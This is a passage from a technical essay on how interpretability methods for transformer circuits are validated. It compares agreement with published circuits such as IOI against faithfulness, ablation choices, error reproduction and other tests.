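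The coset pattern became much sharper as the network's errors on unseen examples approached zero, which suggests that it is part of how the network solves the task. This is a problem for the claim that every network multiplies matrices, which gives no obvious reason for a neuron to be constant within cosets. However, the two accounts overlap mathematically, because any function that is constant on cosets can also be written in terms of irreducible representations. Finding representations in a network therefore doesn't show that it multiplies them, and a network with coset patterns may still contain representations.

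Wu, Jaburi and colleagues tried to reconcile the two accounts in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) and found structure that neither earlier study had described. They also tested whether each explanation could be used to prove, without checking every input, that a network reaches a certain accuracy. This test is demanding because an explanation that leaves out a necessary step is unlikely to support a proof, even if it sounds right to a judge. The earlier explanations alone didn't give a useful guarantee. The new one did for many of the networks, though not all.

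*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) develops a theory of how networks learn group composition for any finite group, and argues that they learn irreducible representations. This supports the first account's choice of features, but it is also compatible with the evidence for cosets, since a network could build coset neurons from the same representations.

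Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 6 = 4. Researchers had worked out that a network can do this by representing each number as an angle and adding the angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this the Clock algorithm and showed that similar networks can learn a different one.

In the Pizza algorithm, the network in effect finds the midpoint between the two numbers on the clock face. For 1 + 3, the midpoint lies towards 2, and for 10 + 6, it lies towards 8. The midpoint of every pair that adds up to 4 on the clock is on the line through 2 and 8. The method fails when the numbers are opposite each other, like 2 and 8, because their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which is on every such line. A network can get around this by using several clock faces on which the numbers are arranged differently.

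Small changes to a network's design or starting point can determine which algorithm it learns, and some networks run more than one at once. The Clock account was therefore correct for the networks where researchers had found it, but equal performance on the same task is not enough reason to use it as the reference for another network.

### Sorting the failures

These cases call for different responses when a new interpretation disagrees with the reference.

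| Problem with the reference | Example | How to treat a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "Value fetcher" for head 14.13, probably | Test the head again and correct the label |
| Incomplete | IOI position signal, with no mention of "and" | Give credit for the added detail if a test confirms it |
| Task-bound | "Negative name mover" for head 10.7 | Check whether the task role follows from the new label |
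| Not transferable between models | Clock algorithm for modular addition | Establish the mechanism in the model under study first |

Some cases are hard to classify. The label for head 2.6 in Pythia-160M is either wrong or correct only for a particular task, depending on what the head does in IOI sentences. The representation account of S₅ is at least incomplete, and it may be wrong about how some networks combine their inputs. Wang and colleagues' original guess about distance in IOI was wrong, but they had presented it as a guess, so repeating it as a finding adds another error.

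A scorer can't tell which row applies from the disagreement alone. Someone has to re-examine the model, and for most circuits nobody has done this as thoroughly as for IOI. A circuit may have no published corrections only because it has been studied less.

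## Agreement with a published circuit compared with interventions on the model

A published circuit can be wrong, so a test that needs no reference would help. The usual candidate is faithfulness, but faithfulness scores depend heavily on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. A circuit can also be faithful while agreeing poorly with the reference, or the reverse.

### One circuit, several faithfulness scores

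Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that researchers make when they measure faithfulness:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or single neurons
- whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them
- what to put in place of the original values
- which token positions to ablate
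- whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to interfere with the circuit or with everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, including those on IOI, greater-than and docstring, and no two had made the same six choices.

Wang and colleagues obtained the IOI circuit's score of 87% by ablating whole heads, replacing them with averages, and keeping each head of the circuit only at the token positions where it has a role. But their circuit also specifies which heads send information to which. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated every connection outside the circuit, the median score rose well above 100%. A score above 100% is also a failure, because it means the circuit's output favors the right name more strongly than the full model's does.

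Ablating whole heads leaves intact some connections that the published account doesn't include, such as a direct route from a previous token head to a name mover. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that this kind of test can make a circuit look better than it is, because its components may rely on unidentified connections.

Ignoring the token positions in the published circuit consistently lowered the IOI score. So did replacing averages with activations from a single other prompt, although this second difference wasn't statistically significant for connections. Miller and colleagues point out that a score above 100% or below 0% would have made the original researchers less confident and might have led them to include different connections.

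The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Dividing for each prompt first and then averaging the ratios gives much higher scores. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.5 and 1.1. The ratio of the averages is 2.3/2.05, or 112%. The separate ratios are 88% and 1,100%, which average 594%.

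Miller and colleagues found prompts with ratios in the tens of thousands of percent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues that very poor scores on prompts where the model's score is close to zero are an artifact of the metric, not a serious defect in the circuit. That seems right for the outliers, but the ratios for the middle half of the IOI prompts also spanned up to 50 percentage points, which a few near-zero prompts can't explain.

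### A compiled model with two correct circuits

The type of ablation can even change which circuit is correct. In the Tracr model that computes the running fraction of "x" tokens, the attention head needs each token's position in order to average over the tokens so far. It gets the positions directly from the input, through a single connection. Replacing what this connection carries with zeros erases the positions, so the connection has to be in the circuit. But the third token is in position 3 in every prompt, so replacing it with activations from another prompt changes nothing, and the connection doesn't belong in the circuit by that test.

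Conmy and colleagues used the connections needed under zero ablation as their reference, but in their main comparison the algorithms used activations from corrupted prompts. This mismatch helps explain the algorithms' low scores on this model and on the one that reverses a list. Miller and colleagues changed the reference to the connections needed when the activations come from other prompts. They also adjusted SP and HISP to work on connections instead of whole components. All three algorithms then recovered both circuits perfectly.

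They conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until someone specifies the ablation. For IOI, zero ablation requires the circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name. Replacing activations with their averages over IOI-like prompts preserves that information, so the circuit only needs the components that distinguish between the names. Even for the compiled model, whose workings are known, the ablation determines how much of the model counts as part of the task. An overlap score is therefore hard to interpret if the algorithm and the reference used different ablations.

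### Same overlap, different faithfulness

Michael Hanna, who led the greater-than study, later introduced EAP-IG with Pezzelle and Belinkov in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), because EAP's circuits were often unfaithful despite sharing many components with circuits found by hand. They concluded that "measuring overlap is no substitute for measuring faithfulness".

One task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The keys on the cabinet are". EAP's circuits for this task were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, because EAP had selected many heads without selecting any connection into them. Such a head receives only corrupted information, so it contributes nothing to the circuit, however important it is in the full model. After the researchers removed these heads, the circuits with 100 and 200 edges were empty. The other methods did better because they all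 included the edge from the input to the first MLP layer. A circuit's heads can therefore match a reference perfectly, but the circuit still won't work if the connections into those heads are missing.

The same researchers also ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. The circuit for naming a country from its capital and the circuit for naming a category ("diamonds, and other gems") had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit's faithfulness on the capitals task was 0.61, but the capitals circuit's faithfulness on the category task was only 0.2. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this difference. Across all pairs of tasks, overlap and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86, but the researchers found that moderate overlap was a poor predictor of faithfulness.

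The CircuitKIT comparison on IOI gives a similar result for circuits meant to explain the same task. Seth and colleagues measured faithfulness in two ways, using the same formula:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score on corrupted prompts) / (model's score − score on corrupted prompts)

In one test they pushed everything outside the circuit towards its activations on corrupted prompts, and in the other they replaced it with zeros.

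| Algorithm | Reference heads among its top 15 | Faithfulness, corrupted activations | Faithfulness, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-GP | 10 | 1.000 | 0.217 |
| EAP | 9 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| EAP-IG | 9 | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| IBCircuit | 5 | 0.490 | 0.709 |
| ACDC | 2 | 0.208 | 0.039 |
| CD-T | 0 | 0.894 | 1.000 |

EAP and EAP-IG found the same number of reference heads, but EAP's circuit scored noticeably better under zero ablation. EAP-GP found the most reference heads but had the second-worst zero-ablation score, while CD-T had the best score despite finding none of them.

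Seth and colleagues use CD-T to argue for reporting both faithfulness and overlap with the published circuit. CD-T selected a working set of components that differs from the published IOI circuit. A reader who saw only its faithfulness scores would think it had found the known circuit, and one who saw only the overlap would think it had failed.

This is a good reason to report both agreement with the published circuit and the results of interventions, but CD-T may not have found a rival explanation of IOI. Its top 15 components include every MLP layer in the model, and keeping those layers may be the main reason it performs well when the other components are set to zero.

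The columns also describe different sets of components. The overlap is for each algorithm's top 15, while the faithfulness scores are for larger circuits. Those circuits use a fixed sparsity setting of 0.3, which leaves either 30% or 70% of the 156 components, depending on whether the setting is the fraction kept or removed. So the gap between EAP and EAP-IG may come from components outside the top 15. The scores with zeros may not be very stable either. In an example run elsewhere in the same paper, EAP-IG had an ablation score of 0.33 on IOI instead of 0.70, presumably with different settings.

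### When the more faithful circuit matches fewer answers

Researchers often use faithfulness to choose between circuits, on the assumption that the circuit with the higher score is better. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tests this by comparing circuits in pairs. Each circuit gets two scores:

- F is its faithfulness on 100 prompts, measured as the KL divergence from the full model's predictions with the sign reversed, so that higher is better.
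- Q is how often it gives the same answer as the full model on 100 different prompts. (For greater-than, Q is how often it gives a valid end year.)

If B is the circuit with the higher Q and W is the other one, faithfulness misranks the pair when

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

The two circuits in a pair are always the same size, because a larger circuit might match more answers just by keeping more of the model. To get pairs of equal size without a search algorithm, the researchers edited the reference circuits. A 10% edit of the IOI circuit, for example, removes 96 of its 963 edges and adds 96 edges from elsewhere in the model. When they calculated both scores using activations from other prompts, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits on IOI, greater-than, docstring and acronyms.

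The researchers then tried circuits from four algorithms. They ran each algorithm 30 times per task and compared only circuits from the same algorithm. One of the algorithms, Edge-SP, is a version of subnetwork probing that selects edges.

| Algorithm | Pairs misranked | Average loss of Q in those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points |
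| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 points |

A score unrelated to the circuits would misrank about half the pairs, so faithfulness is informative here. The losses are also small. With 100 test prompts, one percentage point is one prompt, so most misranked pairs are nearly tied, and different prompts could reverse some of them.

The problem is much worse with zero ablation. On the greater-than task, faithfulness measured this way misranked 53.4% of the pairs of edited circuits, about as many as random guessing would. In those pairs, the circuit ranked higher by faithfulness had a Q that was on average 25.5 percentage points lower than the other circuit's.

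Some disagreement between F and Q comes from how the measures are defined. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.51 and "John" 0.49. One circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.90 and 0.10. The first circuit has a KL divergence of 0.0008 but changes the answer, while the second has a divergence of 0.49 and keeps it. The second scores better on Q, but many researchers would call the first a better copy of the model.

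The researchers suggest that ablation itself causes many of the misrankings. The components inside a circuit still take inputs from outside it, and ablation replaces those inputs, which may favor one circuit over another. To test this, they restored some of the model's original signals outside the circuits for 100 misranked pairs. In 96 pairs, they found a set of signals whose restoration made the circuit with the higher Q rank higher on faithfulness. They tried up to 50 random sets for each pair, so a set could have worked by chance, but they counted it only if it also worked on separate prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

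The published circuits also received a Q score. The IOI circuit matched the model's answers 99% of the time, better than the average for any of the four algorithms. The docstring circuit matched only 34%. EAP-IG's circuits averaged 34.5%, ACDC's 36.0% and Edge-SP's 37.2%, all with the same number of edges, so none of these docstring circuits reproduces the model well. An algorithm that returned exactly the published docstring circuit would have perfect overlap but a slightly lower Q score than most of the alternatives.

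Q is also an intervention test, because measuring it requires ablating everything outside the circuit and recording the circuit's answer. The researchers acknowledge that a circuit could match the model's answers without using the model's mechanism. A misranked pair therefore shows that two intervention scores disagree, but not which circuit is closer to the model's mechanism.

### Whether a circuit makes the model's mistakes

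Matching a model's answers is easy on a task that the model nearly always gets right. In a 2026 study, GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. A rule that always gave the right name would therefore match the model 99.1% of the time without describing its mechanism. The study's figures imply that the published IOI circuit matches the model about 98.8% of the time, slightly less often than this rule would.

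In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) therefore looked separately at the prompts the model gets wrong. A circuit gets credit on these prompts only if it gives the same wrong answer as the model. Several of these researchers had also worked on the study of misranking.

| Circuit | Replacement outside the circuit | Faithfulness | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
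|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, IOI | Averages | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Published, IOI | Another prompt's activations | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| EAP-IG, IOI | Averages | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Published, docstring | Averages | 1.017 | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| Published, docstring | Another prompt's activations | 0.765 | 47.2% | 38.9% |

When activations outside the published IOI circuit are replaced with their averages, the circuit gives the right name on about 85% of the prompts where the full model gives the wrong one. The circuit therefore does the task better than the model it is supposed to explain, and whatever causes most of the model's errors must lie outside it. When the replacement activations come from another prompt, the circuit repeats more of the model's errors, but it also fails on almost 9% of the prompts the model gets right, so some of the repeated errors may be coincidental.

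One objection is that errors tend to occur where the model barely prefers one answer, so a small disturbance can change the result. Zhang and colleagues matched prompts with and without errors by how strongly the model preferred its answer. Matching reduced or removed some gaps on other benchmarks, but a gap remained for every IOI circuit in the table.

They then searched for the missing parts. The IOI circuit includes each head only at certain token positions, and they added 63 more combinations of a head and a position. On 26,000 new prompts with 225 errors, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on the other prompts fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. Biasing the original circuit towards the repeated name, until its agreement on the other prompts matched that of the expanded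 circuit, reproduced 20.4%.

Some of the errors depend on the object in the sentence. In the 137 newly reproduced errors, the researchers replaced the information that the added heads read from the object with what they would have read from "snack". The circuit then gave the right name on 107 of these prompts. Much of this effect passes through the S-inhibition heads, which the published account describes as responding to the repeated name. That account is incomplete, because information about the object can also change what these heads send.

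The additions also include heads 0.1 and 0.10 at the position of the right name. Both were already in the published circuit, but only at the second "John". This omission doesn't affect a score that counts heads, because both heads are on the list before and after the correction.

Zhang and colleagues call error reproduction a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit. Making a circuit worse can easily increase the share of errors it reproduces. When they gave errors half the total weight in ACDC's search, the share of errors reproduced rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on the other prompts fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Whether the test is necessary depends on the claim. A circuit meant only to explain how the model succeeds need not reproduce its errors, but researchers then shouldn't use it to diagnose failures.

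### Exchanging the weights of two heads

Ablation tests whether a set of components is enough for a task, but not whether researchers have sorted those components into the right groups. Haklay and colleagues propose a test of the grouping that doesn't require a published circuit for comparison. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output.

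One intervention exchanges two heads' KQ weights, which determine where each head attends, and another exchanges their OV weights, which determine what each head writes. The effects can differ. For example, a name mover and a negative name mover both attend mainly to "Mary", so exchanging their KQ weights might do little. Exchanging their OV weights should do much more, because the two heads write in opposite directions.

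For each exchange, the researchers measure the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between the model's predictions before and after. Unlike KL divergence, it doesn't depend on which set of predictions comes first. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

distance(h₁, h₂) = ½ × (√JSD from exchanging KQ + √JSD from exchanging OV)

If the two divergences are 0.04 and 0.16, the distance is ½ × (√0.04 + √0.16) = ½ × (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.3. Results were averaged over 40 examples of each task.

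A silhouette score then measures how well a grouping fits these distances. For each head, a is its average distance to the others in its group, and b is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. If a = 0.3 and b = 0.4, the score is 0.25. The average over all heads ranges from −1 to 1, and higher scores mean tighter and better separated groups.

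| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run | Correlation with agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.739 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.034 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.506 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.318 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.378 |

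Greater-than is missing, presumably because the test compares only attention heads and the published account puts all of that circuit's heads in one group.

The published groups score better than random ones on every task, which is independent evidence that they correspond to something in the model. But their scores are far from 1, and on coloured objects they are hardly better than the agent's average. The agent's best run beats them on three of the five tasks. Either the agent sometimes finds better groups than the original researchers did, or the swap test misses distinctions that the researchers had good reasons to make.

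The last column gives the Kendall correlation between a grouping's silhouette score and its component assignment accuracy, where accuracy measures agreement with the published groups. A value of 0.739 means that when two groupings differ on both measures, the one with the better silhouette score agrees better with the published groups about 87% of the time. On Pythia-160M, this happens about 52% of the time, and the correlation is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.81).

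Haklay and colleagues don't explain the exception. The published groups for Pythia-160M may be too fine. If heads 9.1, 9.5 and 8.9 all work by copy suppression, a grouping that put them together would probably score higher on the swap test and lower on agreement with the published groups. An easy check would be to score the published groups again with those three heads merged.

The test can also mislead in both directions. Exchanging two heads that hardly affect the task changes little, so they seem alike even if they do different things. Heads with the same role in different layers may seem different, because training adapted each head's weights to the residual stream at its own layer. The silhouette score also doesn't depend on the written descriptions, so if an agent called every name mover an S-inhibition head and vice versa, its score would stay the same. Haklay and colleagues present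 the test as a proof of concept, useful for choosing the most coherent of several runs when there is no reference.

### What each kind of test can catch

Comparing a circuit with a published one can reveal a missing component even when the circuit scores better on an intervention test without it. For example, a published circuit that includes the negative name movers shows when an algorithm has left them out. Wang and colleagues' completeness test could also reveal the omission, but there are too many possible sets of heads to try them all. Someone who already knows about the negative heads can test for them directly.

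Interventions on the model can reveal faults in the published circuit, such as the IOI circuit's failure to reproduce some of the model's errors. They can also reveal that an interpretation includes the right heads but misses a connection between them, which counting heads wouldn't detect.

Neither kind of test reliably detects contamination. An agent that recites the published IOI circuit gets perfect overlap, and its circuit is exactly as faithful as the published one, because ablation measures how well a set of components works regardless of how they were chosen.

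Ablation scores depend only on which components a circuit contains, so the IOI circuit gets the same score whether someone labels head 9.9 a name mover or an induction head. Testing the label requires an intervention whose result the label predicts. If head 9.9 copies names, replacing "Mary" with another name at the position it attends to should make it promote that name instead. An induction head should respond to a change in the preceding token. The result can count for or against a label regardless of whether any reference uses it.

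## What agreement on known components implies about unstudied ones

Researchers check a method on known components because they want to use it on other ones. Krzyzanowski's nine matches are interesting mainly for what they suggest about the other 135 heads in GPT-2 small. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The method's interpretations match the published ones for some components.
2. The published interpretations are correct.
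3. The match comes from the method's ability to detect what components do.
4. The method works about as well on unstudied components as on studied ones.
5. So most of its interpretations of unstudied components are correct.

The second premise sometimes fails, since researchers have revised several published interpretations. The third is weaker if the annotator already knows the answers. Even with a correct reference and a blinded annotator, the argument can fail in other ways.

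### How much a few matches can show

Suppose a method matches seven known heads out of seven. If it gets a share p of all heads right and the seven are a random sample, the probability of this result is p⁷. This probability is below 5% when p is below 0.65, so 0.65 is the one-sided 95% lower bound on the success rate. A perfect score is therefore compatible with a method that mislabels 35% of heads, or about 48 of the other 137 in GPT-2 small.

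| Matches | Lower bound on success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 of 11 | 20% |
| 6 of 7 | 48% |
| 7 of 7 | 65% |
| 9 of 9 | 72% |
| 29 of 29 | 90% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

Krzyzanowski's list would give a lower bound of 72%, and his five matches among 11 IOI heads would give 20%. Neither is a fair estimate, because the list left out the misses and the 11 heads come from a table of notable heads. To support a claim of 90%, a method needs 29 matches in a row, more than the number of heads in the IOI circuit.

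The calculation also treats each head as a separate test, but a method that recognises one of the induction heads on Krzyzanowski's list will probably recognise the others.

### Known heads are easier than most

Circuit researchers look for components with large, clear effects. A head that does a little of several things is less likely to stand out, so few such heads have become reference cases.

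Such heads seem to be common. In Krzyzanowski's survey, 26 of the 144 heads had one or two fairly clear themes and the other 118 were more mixed. A method that correctly labeled 90% of the clear heads and 30% of the mixed ones would be correct for about 41% of all heads. If researchers tested it on seven clear heads, it would label all seven correctly 48% of the time, compared with 0.2% of the time for seven heads chosen at random.

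Those success rates are invented, but a method can work in one part of a model and not in the next. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, trained a two-layer transformer to decide whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "A or not B". In the first layer, attention patterns showed how the model reads a formula, because the second variable in each clause attends mainly to itself and the first. In the second layer, attention had nearly the same effect on the answer for every formula, so its patterns didn't explain the decision, and the researchers had to study individual MLP neurons instead. The success of attention patterns in the first layer was not a good reason to expect them to explain the second.

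A more direct approach is to choose 30 heads at random, interpret them, and test each interpretation with interventions. If all 30 passed, the bound of about 90% would apply to the heads researchers want to know about. This takes much more work than looking up nine published labels.

### Errors that the method and the reference share

A new method can also match a reference because both are wrong in the same way. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, researchers found the early circuits by ablating and patching components by hand, and most circuit-finding algorithms build on activation patching too.

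Suppose the published labels and the new method's labels are each wrong for 20 out of 100 heads. If the errors are independent, both are right on 64 heads and both are wrong on only four, so they agree on 64 to 68 heads and nearly all the matches are correct. If both make the same errors on the same 20 heads, they agree on all 100, but a fifth of the matches are wrong.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example of how this could happen. Yavuz asked a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected MLP neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the same 12 selected neurons reduced the preference by 24% on ten new questions, and repeating the selection on those questions found the same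 strongest neuron every time.

When Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with their values from other capital questions, the model's preference hardly changed. The values were nearly the same for every question, so the neurons probably don't carry information about any particular city. Zeroing them removed a constant that the model relies on, which made the result look like a successful replication. Two teams that both used zeros could therefore agree, probably wrongly, that these neurons store facts about capitals.

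Psychologists have long had to validate tests of things they can't observe directly, such as anxiety. Sometimes there is no fully adequate measure to compare a new test with. For these cases, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) proposed checking whether the test's scores relate to other observations as a theory of the trait predicts.

Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that agreement between two very similar methods shows that a measurement is reliable, meaning it gives consistent results. Evidence that it is valid requires agreement between methods that are as different as possible, which psychologists call convergent validity. The scores must also distinguish one trait from another.

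The same approach could work for attention heads. Researchers could use two methods to score all 144 heads for induction and duplicate token detection. One method would measure attention on random repeated tokens, and the other would count how many of a head's top SAE features fit the role. The correlations in this table are invented.

| Scores compared | Roles | Methods | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
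| Induction by attention and by features | Same | Different | 0.6 |
| Induction by attention, duplicate token by features | Different | Different | 0.1 |
| Induction and duplicate token, both by attention | Different | Same | 0.7 |

The two methods agree about induction much more than they would if the scores were unrelated to the role. However, the attention scores for the two roles are even more similar, which suggests that the attention method has trouble telling the roles apart. Campbell and Fiske's standard requires the correlation in the top row to be higher than both of the others.

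By this standard, Kissane and colleagues' evidence about heads 5.1 and 5.5 is strong, because SAE features and attention scores are quite different methods and both distinguished the two heads. Agreement between EAP and a circuit found by patching is weaker evidence, because EAP estimates the effects of patching.

### Methods tuned on the same circuits

Researchers have tested methods on the IOI circuit since 2022, and when a method does badly there, they can adjust it and try again. Suppose a team tries 20 variants of a method, each of which gets 60% of heads right. Any one variant has a 2.8% chance of getting seven out of seven heads right, but if the variants' results are independent, there is a 43% chance that at least one of the 20 will.

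The choice of metric for ACDC showed how a reference can influence a method's design. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) is a more recent example. It focused on IOI because IOI is so well studied. Standard SAEs worked poorly when the researchers tried to control the model's answers by changing a few features. The results became much better after they tried newer types of SAE and improved how they chose SAEs for this purpose.

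It's normal to develop a method on IOI, but IOI is then no longer an independent test of the improvements. It's hard to say how much tuning inflates published results without comparable circuits that nobody used during development. Makelov and colleagues did include two smaller case studies on other tasks.

### Whether there is only one answer to match

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation can meet the usual criteria for a good one. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

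They ran every possible circuit in this network by itself and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. For example, a neuron's activation might be 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only the second is 1, 0.6 when only the first is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. If activations above 0.3 count as "on", the neuron computes OR. With a cutoff of 0.55 it copies the first input, and with a cutoff of 0.8 it computes AND. In total, the 85 circuits had 45,543 interpretations whose gates all fitted the activations, an average of 536 per circuit.

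They also worked in reverse, starting with two possible algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that responded to interventions as each algorithm's intermediate steps should. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and they could be mapped onto the network in 159 ways.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates reduced the number, though only up to four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

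These networks are far simpler than a language model, and a circuit has to get only four input combinations right, with some added noise. Real tasks should rule out many more explanations. Some of the 536 interpretations may also differ only in where they place a cutoff. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

If many interpretations satisfy the same criteria, a mismatch with the reference doesn't show that the new interpretation is wrong. A match is then more surprising, but it may occur because both teams prefer simple algorithms or familiar roles.

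One reply is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues take this position seriously, and suggest stricter causal criteria or several complementary tests for anyone who wants a unique explanation. The reply is reasonable, but it makes agreement with a reference less important, since researchers could test prediction and control directly.

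Another reply is that different circuits may be versions of one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* applied ACDC to a copying task in five Pythia models, using tokens that were rare or common in the training data. The search found 75 circuits with different connections, even when the researchers repeated it with tokens of similar frequency. But connections found with one set of tokens also worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections found with most of the token sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

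Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, got a less reassuring result by varying the search settings. In a preregistered study, Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of published settings on IOI in GPT-2 small, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. The most common result placed the mechanism mainly in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late layers. The circuits also behaved differently 40% of the time, and their agreement was close to chance (a kappa of 0.015).

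Some of this disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, so they could overlap by at most 1% with a circuit that had 1,000. The smallest circuits disagreed 48% of the time, so many of them may not do the task at all. But when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs still disagreed about which layers were most important. With this many defensible settings, a researcher who knows the reference has many chances to find a combination that matches it.

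Yavuz found that separate groups of neurons can each be enough to change a model's answer. In one example, the question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz replaced the values of 12 neurons with their values from a question about who the main character was, and the preferred answer changed from "Scar" to "Simba". This worked in 28 of 32 similar cases across three models. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. If two methods each found one of these subsets, their results would have zero overlap even though both subsets change the answer. The study used small models and few questions, so it's unclear how common this is.

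### The case for checking known components anyway

Known components can serve as positive controls for an interpretability method. A laboratory that tests water for lead also tests a sample known to contain lead. If that sample comes back negative, the laboratory can't trust its other negative results.

When a reference component is easy to interpret, failing the check is stronger evidence about a method than passing it. Suppose a sound method matches an easy head 95% of the time and an unsound one matches it 60% of the time. By the same odds calculation as for contamination, a match multiplies the odds that the method is sound by only 1.6, while a miss divides them by 8.

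*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives a good example of a positive control. The researchers found no reliable evidence that models process rare and common tokens differently, but their tests might have missed a difference. To check, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components in six models, and the tests detected the difference. This makes the negative result much more credible.

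In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers, while it started three video games. They forced each of its 3,510 transistors to stay on, one at a time, and checked whether each game still produced its first image.

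Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors in the chip stopped every game tested. Each of another 200 stopped two games, and each of a further 186 stopped only one. Transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and none is specialised for a game. But someone who didn't know how the chip worked might conclude that some of those 186 were "Donkey Kong transistors". An interpretability researcher who names an attention head after the one task that its ablation disrupts risks the same mistake.

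Other methods were partly right. One analysis correctly found that the processor's registers, which store values, affect its accumulator, which holds results. For one game, though, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Another reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns over time. Some closely followed the processor's clock, and one followed the signal for reading or writing memory.

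The clock result is a particular problem for arguing from known components to unknown ones. A researcher who knew only about the clock might have trusted the other patterns because the method recovered the clock. Yet Jonas and Kording say the analysis gave little insight into how the processor handles information. They also chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results.

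Jonas and Kording accept that a chip is very different from a brain, but they point out that the chip should be easier to understand in many ways. It is much smaller, it has one type of transistor, and they could observe and change everything in it. A method's failure on the chip is therefore a reason to doubt it on a brain. But a failed control isn't always decisive, since EAP did poorly on planted circuits and much better on IOI.

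A method also needs negative controls, where there should be nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it pictures of people. Standard analyses at the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotions. The paper warns that several interpretability methods, including SAEs and some causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Decoy heads from a scrambled model, like those suggested for blinded annotators, would test whether a method does this.

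### Tests that allow a different answer

Makelov and colleagues wanted to use what researchers know about IOI without requiring an SAE to learn the same features. They described each prompt by three attributes: the right name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. They then approximated the activations at several places in the IOI circuit as a sum:

activation ≈ overall average + right-name part + repeated-name part + order part

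The "Mary" part of a head's output is its average activation on prompts where Mary is the right name, minus its average on all prompts. If one number in the output averages 2.6 on those prompts and 2.0 on all prompts, its "Mary" part is 0.6. To change the right name from Mary to Alice, the researchers subtract the "Mary" part and add the "Alice" part. They call these parts supervised features because computing them requires knowing each prompt's attributes, such as the right name.

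The supervised features set a standard for what an SAE could achieve. Makelov and colleagues compared SAEs with them in three ways:

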